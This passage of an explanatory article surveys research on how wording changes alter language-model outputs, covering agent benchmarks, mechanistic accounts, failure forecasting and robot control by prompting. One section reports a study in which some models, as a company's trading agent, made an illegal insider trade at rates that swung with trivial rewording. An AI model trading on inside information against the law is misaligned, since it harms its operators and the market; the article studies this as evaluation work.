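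The 15 models were released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash), and include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. For each task, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases that imitate how people type, with abbreviations, typos and unfinished sentences. A question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". Another paraphrase named France and Paris, so the agent didn't have to work them out. In τ-bench, the simulated customer kept writing in the casual style for the rest of the conversation.

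Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, lists $R_{\text{prompt}}$, the ratio of accuracy on the paraphrases to accuracy on the original wording. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the ratio ranges from 0.76 to 0.96 across the 15 agents, with a mean of 0.86. GPT-5.5 scores 0.95 and Claude 3 Haiku scores 0.83.

The agents handled tool failures much better. When software caused faults in 20% of tool calls, such as timeouts or server errors, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents can tolerate genuine technical failures yet stumble over a rephrased request.

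The contrast may be partly due to how mild the faults were. According to the study's pseudocode, the software that injected a fault then retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive attempts. About one fault in ten would have remained after all three ($0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3$), so the agents would have seen an error in about 2% of their calls, whereas the paraphrases affected every task from the first line.

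Results also differ greatly between the two benchmarks, which the averages don't show. The τ-bench figures below come from Princeton's pages for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3 Haiku. The last column is the accuracy multiplied by the ratio.

| Agent on τ-bench | Accuracy, original wording | $R_{\text{prompt}}$ | Implied accuracy on paraphrases |
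|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 1.00 | 79.5% or more |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 67.7% | 0.89 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2, no extended reasoning | 60.3% | 0.87 | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 42.3% | 0.74 | 31% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 1.00 | 20.5% or more |

GPT-5.5 and Claude 3 Haiku both have a ratio of 1, although GPT-5.5 completes most of the tasks and Claude 3 Haiku fails four out of five. A weak agent can keep its ratio at 1 by continuing to fail. With only 26 tasks, chance can also shift an accuracy by several points. Because the ratio can't exceed 1, chance can only lower it for an agent that is unaffected by wording. An agent with a ratio of 0.95 may therefore not be sensitive to wording at all, but a ratio of 0.74 is harder to explain by chance.

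Paraphrasing lowered accuracy most on GAIA. GPT-5.5's average ratio of 0.95 and its perfect ratio on τ-bench imply a ratio of about 0.90 on GAIA. Its GAIA accuracy is 62.8%, according to Princeton's summary page for the model, so paraphrasing lowered it by about six points. The agent ranked first for overall reliability on Princeton's GAIA leaderboard has an accuracy of 68.5%, and its published robustness scores imply a ratio of about 0.76, which is a loss of roughly 16 points.

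Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench limits the damage a misreading can do. However a customer phrases a request to change a flight, only a few sequences of database operations make sense. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start with a different web search and move further with each step from the path it would otherwise have taken. If this is right, robustness on a tightly constrained test won't carry over to open-ended work.

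The gap could have other explanations. An informal question may lead the agent to answer less formally, and GAIA's script could then reject a correct answer. The original wording may also be unusually easy for some models. GAIA's questions and answers are on the public web, and while auditing their software, Princeton's researchers found many cases in which an agent had looked up a copy of the answers. They blocked the common ones before producing the final results. But a model could also have seen the questions in training, which would help it most when the wording is identical.

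### Whether to break the law

Each question in the tests so far has a predetermined correct answer. In *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, the research foundation Aithos instead measured what a model chose to do. It used a published scenario in which a model works as a trading agent for a company close to bankruptcy. A colleague passes on a tip about an unannounced merger and mentions that management would be unhappy if anyone discovered that they had traded on inside information. The measure is the violation rate, the share of runs in which the model makes the illegal trade.

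Aithos wrote 36 versions of the scenario. Some changed only a name, others changed punctuation or formatting, and others rewrote the whole text. Aithos ran each version 300 times on each of seven models, six from 2025 and one from December 2024, at a temperature of 0.7. With 300 runs, chance produces an error of about three percentage points when the violation rate is near one half.

GPT-5, the open model GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make the trade under every wording. Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3.1, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-235B did not. Three of those four made the trade in none of the runs under one wording and in 70% to 88% under another. Llama's spread was 88.7 points, and changing only the name of its employer had a large effect:

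| Name of the company | Llama 3.3's violation rate |
|---|---|
| Meridian Partners | 43.0% |
| Granite Capital | 53.0% |
| WhiteStone Inc | 77.3% |
| Phoenix Asset Management | 88.3% |

Changing the company's name clearly preserves the meaning, since the name has no apparent bearing on whether to break the law. The full rewrites preserve it less exactly. In the published example, a loss of 7% becomes 8%, a merger becomes an acquisition, and the announcement now comes "tomorrow", which adds some urgency. A careful person should still decline, but such small changes to the facts may be part of why rewordings had the largest effects overall.

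Scoring errors can't explain these results, because nobody compared the model's phrasing with a reference answer. Random sampling can't explain them either, since Aithos found that wording had a far larger effect than temperature.

The three models that refused every time may still be sensitive to wording. An increase from 43.0% to 88.3% multiplies the odds of a violation by ten. If a new company name had the same effect on a model that makes the trade once in 10,000 runs, the rate would rise to about once in 1,000, and 300 runs would usually contain no violations before or after the change. Aithos also says that refusing here doesn't establish general robustness. The refusals are still far better than Llama's behaviour for a company that runs the model once, but an undetected tenfold increase could matter to a company that runs it millions of times.

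All four models that made the trade also committed more violations, on average, in the original scenario than in the altered versions. Aithos suggests that the edits may have removed subtle cues that push models towards the trade, or that the models may have been trained on the published study and learned to imitate the behaviour it describes. Either way, a safety test that uses only one well-known wording may be a poor guide to how a model behaves under others. In this case it would have overestimated the danger, and with another scenario it could underestimate it.

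### Size, age and reasoning

The evidence on whether newer models are steadier depends on the measure used. Hua and colleagues also used their judge to score two older models. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the standard deviation across paraphrased prompts fell from 14.1 points with the script to 1.8 with the judge, and for the first Mistral 7B it fell from 3.9 to 1.0. They conclude that average accuracy was already fairly stable in those models, so newer ones had less to fix than people thought. They don't give flip rates for the older models, so individual answers may have become steadier since.

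Among agents, Rabanser and colleagues report that the latest frontier models generally improved a little on paraphrased tasks, and that robustness tends to rise with size. But across the 15 agents on Princeton's dashboard, the correlation between accuracy and $R_{\text{prompt}}$ is only about 0.12. The agents with the second-highest and lowest ratios have accuracies of 71% and 53% respectively, while an agent with 28% accuracy has a ratio of 0.91. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will respond to rewording, although the low correlation doesn't prove that capability has no effect, since weak agents can have high ratios. When models repeated an identical task, smaller ones were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to attempt the same task.

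Size doesn't explain the insider-trading results either. GPT-OSS-120B refused throughout, while Qwen3-235B, which has about twice as many parameters, behaved differently depending on the wording. The difference more likely comes from what the developers trained each model to refuse, although the test can't confirm this. In an earlier medical study that Alkaeed summarises, distracting sentences lowered the scores of Llama 2 7B and Mistral by 20% and 38%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less affected, but those four models also differ in much more than size.

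The evidence that reasoning reduces sensitivity is better, but mixed. Zhang and colleagues added gibberish to GPT-5.4's prompts and found that, in the same model, turning on even a low level of reasoning sharply reduced instability. Rabanser and colleagues found reasoning models generally more reliable than others, though their reliability improved more slowly than their accuracy. For GPT-5.2 on τ-bench, the highest reasoning setting changed $R_{\text{prompt}}$ only from 0.87 to 0.89. The two figures come from different editions of the dashboard, and a gap that small is not meaningful with 26 tasks. The implied accuracy on paraphrases still rose from 53% to 61%, so a user who types carelessly would be better off with reasoning, even if careless typing reduced accuracy about as much as before. Reasoning may help a model discard plainly irrelevant text but help less when a request has become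 terse or vague.

Part of any improvement in stability also follows from higher accuracy. Two prompts that both score 95% can disagree on at most 10% of questions, so a model that does this well on a benchmark can't flip often. The same model may flip much more on harder questions, as Gemma 2 did on 48% of GPQA questions compared with 14% of ARC-Challenge questions. Difficulty isn't the only factor, since Rabanser and colleagues found no clear trend in robustness across GAIA's three difficulty levels. Still, when an old model and a new one are compared on the same questions, higher accuracy can look like greater stability. A fairer test would compare them on tasks where their accuracy is similar.

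## Why small changes alter the output, and whether the effect can be foreseen

A language model computes its output by arithmetic, so anyone with access to the network can in principle trace the effect of an edit from the prompt to the answer. Tracing it shows how a small change can have a large effect. It is harder to explain why one harmless edit changes a model's scores a lot and another hardly changes them.

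### From one changed word to a different answer

If "goes" replaces "belongs" in the first line of the kitchen prompt, the tokenizer produces a different number for that word, and the network looks up a different vector, a long list of numbers that represents the token. Each layer then updates the vector at every position, partly by drawing on earlier positions through attention, so the vectors after the changed word also differ, including the one at the final "Place:", where the prompt ends. Researchers call these intermediate vectors hidden states. The model computes its scores for the next token from the last hidden state, so the scores of "cupboard" and "fridge" both shift.

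Whether the answer changes depends on how far apart the scores were. The score of "cupboard" minus the score of "fridge" is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. If these are the only two possible answers, log-odds of 0.2 give "cupboard" a probability of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.2}} \approx 0.55 .$$

Suppose the new word lowers the log-odds of "cupboard" by 0.4, to −0.2. The probability of "cupboard" falls to 0.45, and greedy decoding outputs "fridge". If the log-odds had started at 3, the same shift would have lowered the probability only from 0.95 to 0.93, and the answer would have stayed the same.

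In a longer answer, the changed token also affects every later one. After "Fridge, because", the most probable continuation is a reason for using the fridge, even if the model would otherwise have given a good reason for the cupboard. Longer answers also have more tokens that an edit could change. If an edit has a 1% chance of altering the greedy choice at each token, and these chances are independent, it will alter at least one token in a 200-token answer with probability $1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%$. Many of these changes are harmless, such as "Put it in the cupboard" in place of "It goes in the cupboard".

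None of this explains why the shift was 0.4 rather than 0.01. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but each accounts for only some of the effects.

### The pull of common text

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Embers of Autoregression* that a language model, because it learned to predict the next word of internet text, should do better with common tasks and word sequences than with rare ones, even when frequency is irrelevant to the task. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of which a simple fixed procedure can solve. One was rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet.

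| Task given to GPT-4 | What varied | Accuracy, common case | Accuracy, rare case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | Probability of the correct output | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of a list of words | Probability of the correct output | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Usual or unusual version of the rules | 42% | 23% |
| Encode in rot-13 | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |
| Give a public figure's date of birth | How often web text mentions the person | 99% | 23% |

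One of GPT-4's errors illustrates the effect. The message was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", in a cipher with a shift of 12, which is far rarer online than a shift of 13. GPT-4 decoded it as a fluent but incorrect English sentence, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

McCoy and colleagues explain the role of the output with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\, P(\text{output}) .$$

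They claim only that a model's behaviour should look as if it computed the two factors separately. Suppose a prompt fits the correct answer 12 times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong answer is 10 times as common in the training text. The odds are then 12 to 10 in favour of the correct answer, a probability of 55%. If a rewording reduces the 12 to 8, the probability drops to 44% and the wrong answer becomes more likely.

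This account would explain the bias towards common label names that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3. McCoy and colleagues also think that models are sensitive to a prompt's wording because they are trained on word sequences. But rewording a question mainly changes the probability of the input, which had the least consistent effect in their experiments. It made a significant difference when GPT-4 encoded text in rot-13, but not when it reversed words, wrote Pig Latin or formed acronyms. In the counting tasks, the effects of input probability were mostly small, and some went in the opposite direction. The probability of the output mattered in every experiment that varied it.

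Text frequency also can't easily explain why replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the accuracy of one size of Flan-T5 and raised that of another, since both learned from much the same text. It doesn't explain why the last example in a prompt counts for more than the others, either. McCoy and colleagues don't consider the later stage of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions. This stage may have changed the pattern in models released since 2023.

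### Inferring which task the prompt presents

In their 2021 paper on Bayesian inference, Xie and colleagues propose that a model treats a prompt as evidence about which of many familiar tasks it is looking at. During training, predicting the next word of a document is easier for a network that can work out what kind of document it is. A few-shot prompt then calls for the same kind of inference. For a finite set of tasks, the prediction is

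$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{task}} P(\text{output} \mid \text{task}, \text{prompt})\, P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt}) .$$

Here is a made-up prompt that fits two tasks:

```
milk: fridge
rice: shelf
yogurt: fridge
eggs:
```

The list could describe where to keep food at home. Eggs would then usually go in the fridge. It could also describe where a British supermarket puts its stock, and eggs would then go on a shelf. The first three lines fit both tasks equally well. Suppose a version in capitals, with "MILK | FRIDGE" as its first line, looks more like a stock list.

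| | Storage at home | Stock in a shop |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before seeing the prompt | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that such a list uses lower case and colons | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Probability of the task, given lower case and colons | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Chance that such a list uses capitals and bars | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Probability of the task, given capitals and bars | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If each task determines the answer completely, the probability of "fridge" for eggs is 0.6 with the first layout and 0.2 with the second. A more informative example can outweigh the layout. People often keep opened jam in the fridge at home, but shops keep jars on a shelf, so the line "jam: fridge" is more likely in a household list. If it is ten times as likely there as in a shop's list, adding it to the version in capitals raises the probability of the home task from 0.2 to 0.71.

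In this example, a careful person might also rely on the layout, because nothing else in the prompt settles the question. The Bayesian account therefore suggests that some format sensitivity is a reasonable response to an underspecified prompt. The account is less convincing when the prompt states the task. Sclar and colleagues gave their models instructions and at least one demonstration, yet the layout still changed scores.

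Xie and colleagues also consider the boundaries between examples. An ordinary biography rarely gives one person's nationality and then jumps to another person's name, but a few-shot prompt does this repeatedly, and an odd separator makes the prompt even less like ordinary text. Xie and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, predictions approach the best possible ones as examples accumulate, provided each example carries more information about the task than these unnatural boundaries obscure. One assumption is that the separator is not much more likely under one task than another. A question mark after every answer, which produced some of the worst scores in Su and colleagues' experiments, may violate it.

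To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five hidden patterns, or "concepts". Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when the training text contained only one concept or when the prompt used a concept absent from training. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points.

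The theory doesn't explain this last result, because the proof concerns the limit of very many examples. An ideal Bayesian reasoner who considered the examples interchangeable would give the same answer for every order. *AutoElicit* (2024) summarises a study that tested language models for a related property, the martingale property, which roughly requires that a model's predictions not drift on average as it adds examples drawn from those predictions. The models violated it, and the study concluded that their in-context learning is not Bayesian. But *AutoElicit* also cites work by Dalal and Misra that reaches the opposite conclusion, and *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, reports evidence that transformers, the type of network behind these models, imitate a Bayesian predictor. The theory may therefore be a fair approximation of how models use cues about the task.

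### Recognising a task and learning a new one

In Xie and colleagues' theory, the model has already learned every task it can perform, and the prompt only selects one. A model might instead use the examples in the prompt to learn a new mapping from inputs to outputs. These two processes should be sensitive to different edits.

A model that recognises a known task needs only enough cues to identify it, so the layout, label names and type of input should matter more than whether each label is correct. Min and colleagues found roughly this when they replaced correct labels with random ones. The cipher results also suggest that the model recognises known tasks. GPT-4 decoded rot-13 much better than rot-2, which shifts letters by two places, although someone who had learned the general rule could apply it with any shift.

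But recognition can't be the whole explanation. In the numerical task that Liu, Yang and Adomavicius created, GPT-4o-mini could not have learned the weights beforehand. Given only ten rows of exponential inputs, it still predicted much better than always guessing the average would, so it must have extracted some information from those rows. *AutoElicit* also cites findings that networks trained specifically for in-context learning make nearly the same predictions as models fitted by gradient descent, the standard method for training a network's weights.

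If a model learns a mapping from examples, its output should depend on their content and number, and could also depend on their order if it processes them one after another. Renaming the variables also changed GPT-4o-mini's error, which would not happen if the model used only the numbers. It probably combined some learning from the rows with cues from the surrounding text, and either could have made its output unstable.

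### Copying from earlier in the prompt

Attention inside each layer has several parallel components called heads. Some of them, called induction heads, copy from earlier text. They match the current position to an earlier place with similar text and raise the score of the token that came next there.

The kitchen prompt ends with "Place:", which also appears in each of the three demonstrations. "Fridge" follows it twice and "cupboard" once, so copying alone would favour "fridge" for dried pasta. Other parts of the network have to supply the fact that dried pasta keeps without refrigeration. If their influence on the output is too weak, the answer depends on which labels the user happened to include.

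Copying would explain GPT-3's tendency to repeat answers from its demonstrations and to favour the most frequent label. It would also explain why consistent layout helps, since "Place -" in the last line is a poorer match for "Place:" in the examples. It would explain the effect of order only if the heads give more weight to some matches than to others. Liu and colleagues found uneven attention across the rows of their numerical task, but they didn't trace it to copying heads. Copying demonstrations also can't explain why rewording affects prompts that contain no demonstrations. To show that these heads cause particular flips, researchers would have to disable them and check whether the flips disappear.

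### A limit on the change in probability

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, approach the problem mathematically, without assuming anything about tasks or training text. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states that two equivalent prompts produce at some layer, and let $\log \pi(y \mid h)$ be the log-probability that the rest of the network then gives to the next token $y$. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the rest of the network by a straight line around $h_0$:

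$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) = \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)^{\top} (h_1 - h_0) + \text{remainder} .$$

The gradient $\nabla_h$ describes how fast the log-probability changes as each number in the hidden state changes. Liu and Chu drop the remainder and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which states that the product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths:

$$\bigl|\Delta \log \pi\bigr| \;\lesssim\; \bigl\|\nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\bigr\| \cdot \bigl\|h_1 - h_0\bigr\| .$$

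The rewording can't change the token's probability much if the hidden states are close together, the gradient is small, and a linear approximation is accurate.

Liu and Chu measured both quantities in 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, none with more than 4 billion parameters. The main test used 12 prompt templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. In Llama 3.2 3B on ARC-Challenge, the distance between the hidden states of equivalent prompts grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank too slowly to compensate, and the limit rose through the layers in every model. For comparison, they trained an image classifier, which moved pictures of the same class closer together through the first three of its four stages. They conclude that language models are sensitive because they push equivalent prompts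 apart, where other networks would cluster them.

The comparison is flawed because Liu and Chu rescaled every vector to length 1 for the image classifier but not for the language models. Vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so a distance of 70 is possible only without rescaling. Hidden states in these models often get longer from layer to layer, so the distance between two of them can grow even while they point in increasingly similar directions.

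The change can be small even when the limit is high. With a distance of 70 and a gradient of length 0.05, the limit is 3.5, enough for a 33-fold change in probability. But the straight-line change also depends on the angle between the gradient and the difference between the prompts. In a space of 3,000 dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular, so if that difference pointed in a random direction, the change would typically be about 0.06.

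The limit also applies to the probability of a single token, not to the choice between tokens. If an edit lowers the log-probability of all four answer letters by 2, the model still picks the same letter. Such shifts are likely here because only some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:". The others stop after the last option, where a model may continue with something other than a letter. This may also partly explain why, in all but two of the models, the template accounted for more of the variation in the next token's score than the question did. It is a form of the problem that Hua and colleagues identified in likelihood scoring.

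### Where the straight line stops working

The remainder can be ignored only if the hidden states are close together. For example, in a model with two possible answers, when the log-odds of the first answer fall from 0.2 to −0.2, the straight line predicts that its log-probability will drop by 0.18, and the real drop is 0.20. When the log-odds fall from 5 to −5, the straight line predicts a drop of 0.07, but the real drop is 5.0. The second prediction is so far off because the model is very confident at log-odds of 5, where the curve is almost flat, and the gradient there doesn't reflect how steeply the curve falls further on.

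In that case the supposed upper limit would be far below the actual change. The approximation is therefore least informative when a rewording turns a confident answer into its opposite, which is the kind of failure that most needs explaining. Liu and Chu acknowledge that a linear approximation may introduce errors and plan to add second-order terms, but they do not measure the remainder.

They also tried to show that the distance between hidden states causes the sensitivity. They ran the model on one prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the one from an equivalent prompt, and let the computation continue. For Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the correct answer's log-probability differed between equivalent prompts by an average of 2.49 without the intervention, or a twelvefold difference in probability. The average difference fell to 1.66 when the hidden state was replaced a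 quarter of the way through the network, to 1.06 when it was replaced halfway through, and to 0.73 when it was replaced three quarters through.

This confirms that the wording affects the output through the hidden states, but that was bound to be true. Overwriting the hidden states at every position would have made the rest of the computation identical and the difference zero. The procedure also needs the second prompt's hidden state, so it can't be used to determine which of the two prompts gives the better answer.

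Two other results are weaker than they first appear. Within each model family, a higher limit went with a higher score on an existing sensitivity measure, but each family contained only two or three models, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly. Liu and Chu also compared how far different kinds of edits moved the hidden states. Typos usually moved them most, followed by small formatting errors, and then by paraphrases that replaced one to three words. Chatterjee and colleagues instead measured changes in the probability of whole responses, and found that paraphrases mattered more than misspellings for Llama 2 7B. Their paraphrases were not limited to a few words, but the disagreement is still a reason not to treat movement of the hidden states as a substitute for a change in output. Liu and Chu's main text and appendix also contradict each other on whether swapping a word for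 a synonym moves the hidden states more than shifting the words' positions does.

### Deterministic, explicable and predictable

The fact that the network only does arithmetic does not show that prompt sensitivity is predictable. That inference treats three different claims as one.

A model is deterministic if the same prompt always produces the same output. Greedy decoding achieves this when the software also adds numbers in a fixed order. But a deterministic model can still give different answers to two wordings of the same question.

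A change in output can be explained afterwards if someone who has seen both outputs can trace what made them differ. Liu and Chu's overwriting experiment is a crude example of such tracing, and it requires access to the network's internal states.

A failure is predictable if someone can tell, without knowing the right answer, that a particular wording will produce a bad one. Developers and users need this kind of prediction most, because they can always run the prompt but can't tell from the output alone whether it is correct.

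The accounts based on training text and task inference mostly explain changes after they have been observed. If a model does worse with "lacks" than with "excludes", a researcher can suggest that "lacks" was rarer in similar training tasks or led the model to infer a different task, but the same reasoning could have explained the opposite result.

### Forecasting which prompts will fail

Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, tested whether it is possible to predict from the prompt alone if a model will answer it correctly. To build their dataset, PromptSET, they took 11,469 questions from TriviaQA and from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo, another open model, wrote nine variations of each question, and both models then answered the originals and the variations.

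Razavi and colleagues tried three approaches. They asked language models whether they could answer the questions, trained text classifiers on 70% of the questions, and adapted methods that search engines use to estimate whether a query will return good results. The first two rows of this table were calculated from the precision and recall they published, and the ranges cover the two models that answered the questions.

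| | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered correctly | 45–48% | 11% |
| Accuracy of always predicting failure | 52–55% | 89% |
| Accuracy of the best method | 66% | 71% |
| Accuracy of Llama's own forecasts | 47–49% | 17% |

On HotpotQA, none of the methods was as accurate as predicting failure every time, but accuracy is a harsh measure when successes are so rare. The best method was a network trained to predict the success of search queries. About 22% of the prompts it marked as answerable really were, twice the overall rate, so its predictions were somewhat informative. Llama predicted success far too often, on about 93% of the HotpotQA prompts.

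Even the 66% on TriviaQA may be weak evidence that a classifier can predict the effect of wording. Some questions are hard however anyone phrases them, and a classifier that recognised hard questions would do well without knowing which phrasing of a given question would fail. Razavi and colleagues found that a model usually answered more variations of a question correctly when it had answered the original correctly. A stricter test would give the classifier two wordings of the same question, one that worked and one that failed, and have it tell them apart.

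Some of the variations also changed the question's meaning. In one example, "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?" became a question about the "geographical location". The expected answer was still Khartoum, but the new wording no longer specified a city. Razavi and colleagues found that models were more likely to answer correctly when the variation was closer to the original, and suggest that the original questions may have been in the training data. Changes in meaning could also produce this pattern.

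### Searching for the worst wording

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) compared wordings of the same request in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each request in a small general-purpose benchmark, then checked and corrected them by hand. They tested ChatGPT and six open models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral families, all now several generations old. GPT-4 Turbo judged each model's answers against answers it had written itself, so a score of 50% would mean the two were equally good.

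Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.4% with the worst wording of each request, 54.9% with the best, and 29.2% on average over all the wordings. Cao and colleagues picked the best and worst wordings separately for each request and then averaged the scores, so no single style of prompt scored 9.4%, and the 45-point gap is a different kind of spread from those in earlier experiments. With only two wordings per request, the gap averaged 16 points. Noise in the answers or the judge's verdicts would also widen the gap.

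The worst wording for one model was rarely the worst for another, which fits the weak transfer of good formats between models. Cao and colleagues measured agreement between the models' rankings of the 11 wordings with Kendall's $W$, and describe agreement within model families as moderate. But $W$ is high by chance when there are few rankings to compare. For $m$ unrelated rankings its expected value is $1/m$, and the average rank correlation between pairs of models is

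$$\bar\rho = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1} .$$

| Models compared | $m$ | $W$ | $W$ expected by chance | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma family | 2 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Llama family | 3 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| All models | 7 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

Even models from the same family therefore agreed only slightly about which wordings were good.

Information from inside the model was not much more helpful. Cao and colleagues first tried perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a text, but across paraphrases of a single request, its correlation with performance was positive about as often as negative. Gonen and colleagues had reported in 2022 that prompts with lower perplexity tend to work better, as the account based on text frequency would suggest. Cao and colleagues also trained a small network to pick the better of two paraphrases from the hidden states of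 Llama-2-7B-chat, and its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The models couldn't identify good prompts either. When asked which of two wordings would lead to a better answer, the Llama models and ChatGPT chose correctly 50% to 53% of the time. When the choice was between the best and worst wordings, Llama-2-70B-chat had the highest accuracy, at 59%. Having each Llama model rewrite the prompts for its own use lowered its average score by 10 to 14 points.

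Prediction may still be possible despite these failures. The benchmark was small, noisy scores make the better wording hard to identify even in hindsight, and a stronger model might do better. Neither Cao and colleagues nor Razavi and colleagues tried to predict changes from the margin between the leading answers. The log-odds example suggests that this margin would help to identify answers that are close to flipping, but not which rewording would flip them or which answers are confidently wrong under every wording.

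Predictions about groups of prompts have been more successful. Before running their tests, McCoy and colleagues correctly predicted from the training task that accuracy would be lower on rare tasks and improbable answers. Such predictions could help a developer decide where to test most carefully, but they don't identify which sentence will fail. Researchers have looked for more specific rules about which rephrasings work in robot commands, which are a much narrower set of prompts.

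## Robots directed by prompting a general language model

A general language model can control a robot arm through in-context learning if someone first writes the arm's movements as a text list of numbers. The model continues the list, and software turns the new numbers into motion. *In-Context Learning Enables Robot Action Prediction in LLMs* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system, RoboPrompt, built from ordinary text-only models.

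### Turning movements into a prompt

RoboPrompt starts from ten recorded demonstrations of a robot arm doing a task, each more than 200 frames long. The software keeps only the keyframes, the moments when the arm's joints almost stop or the gripper opens or closes. A near-stop usually means that the arm is changing direction, and a change in the gripper means that it is grasping or releasing something. This leaves 5 to 15 frames per demonstration.

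At each keyframe, the software records the gripper's pose (its position and orientation) and whether it is open. It also records where the objects are at the start. On the real robot, a vision model estimates the objects' poses from a colour and depth image. In simulation, Yin and colleagues took each object's exact position from the simulator and left out its orientation.

The software then rounds every measurement. It divides the arm's range in each direction into 100 steps and each rotation into 72 steps of five degrees, so seven whole numbers describe one action: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. Here is a made-up prompt in this style, with one demonstration instead of ten:

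```
{block: [52, 50, 19], bin: [30, 64, 22], put the block in the bin} >
{[52, 50, 34, 0, 36, 18, 1], [52, 50, 19, 0, 36, 18, 0],
 [30, 64, 41, 0, 36, 18, 0], [30, 64, 41, 0, 36, 18, 1]},
{block: [61, 38, 19], bin: [28, 70, 22], put the block in the bin} >
```

The open gripper moves above the block, comes down, closes, carries the block over the bin and opens again. The last line describes a new scene, and a good reply would begin with a pose above the block's new position, such as [61, 38, 34, 0, 36, 18, 1]. The model has to infer from the demonstrations that the gripper should go where the block is, because the prompt doesn't state this.

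The system prompt, a short opening instruction, tells the model that it is a robot with a gripper and should output actions that match the trends in the demonstrations. The software reads the poses from the reply and sends them to the arm one after another. The model gets a description of the scene only once, before the arm moves, so it can't react if the block slips.

### What affects RoboPrompt's success

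Yin and colleagues tested RoboPrompt 25 times on each of 16 simulated tasks. With OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as the model, it succeeded in 51.8% of attempts. VoxPoser and KAT, two earlier methods that also prompt a general model, reached about 21%. RoboPrompt averaged 86% on eight of the tasks, such as pushing a button or closing a jar, but 17.5% on the other eight, which Yin and colleagues describe as more challenging. RVT-2, a policy trained on hundreds of recorded demonstrations, averages 87% over all 16.

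In ten rollouts per task on a real arm, RoboPrompt succeeded 90% of the time at stacking a cube, and 50% of the time at both closing a laptop and unplugging a cable. It also pushed several buttons in a requested order in 80% of rollouts, although the prompt only showed single buttons being pushed.

Yin and colleagues then changed one part of the system at a time:

| Change | Effect on success |
|---|---|
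| Two demonstrations instead of ten | About 40%, down from 51.8% |
| Frames at regular intervals instead of keyframes | Keyframes did better by nearly 20% on average |
| Each action written as three points in space | No improvement |
| Object positions given at every keyframe, not just the start | 0.7% higher |
| Another language model | From 28.3% (Llama 3 8B) to 56.3% (GPT-4o) |
| Extra error in the estimated object poses (two real tasks) | Still successful with moderate error |
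| System prompt paraphrased in two ways | Little change |

Only the last row tests a change that preserves the prompt's meaning. GPT-4o wrote the two paraphrases, which keep most of the original wording and the same description of the format. Ten worked examples also show the model what to do, so its performance may depend little on the system prompt. Similarly, GPT-3 did about equally well with proper and misleading instructions once it had 16 demonstrations. The paraphrase result is an average, which could hide changes on individual tasks.

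Yin and colleagues didn't reword the command itself. In a task such as "close the laptop", the command is the same in every demonstration and in the question, so the model could succeed without using it. The command matters when it distinguishes one rollout from another, as when "push the red button" specifies one of four buttons. Replacing "red" with "crimson" in the question alone would be a better test than rewording "close the laptop".

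The RoboPrompt experiments didn't vary the order of the demonstrations either. In Liu, Yang and Adomavicius's numerical task, reversing ten rows of examples changed GPT-4o-mini's prediction error considerably. RoboPrompt also gives the model ten rows of numbers, and it scored 44.8% with GPT-4o-mini. However, an arm may tolerate part of such an error. If the arm's range in one direction is a metre, each step is a centimetre, and a gripper that lands a centimetre off can still press a large button. The pose-error test also suggests some tolerance, since the vision model's estimates were already off by an average of 1.7 centimetres and 4.6 degrees. Tasks that need precise contact tolerate less variation in the numbers.

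### Demonstrations borrowed from other tasks

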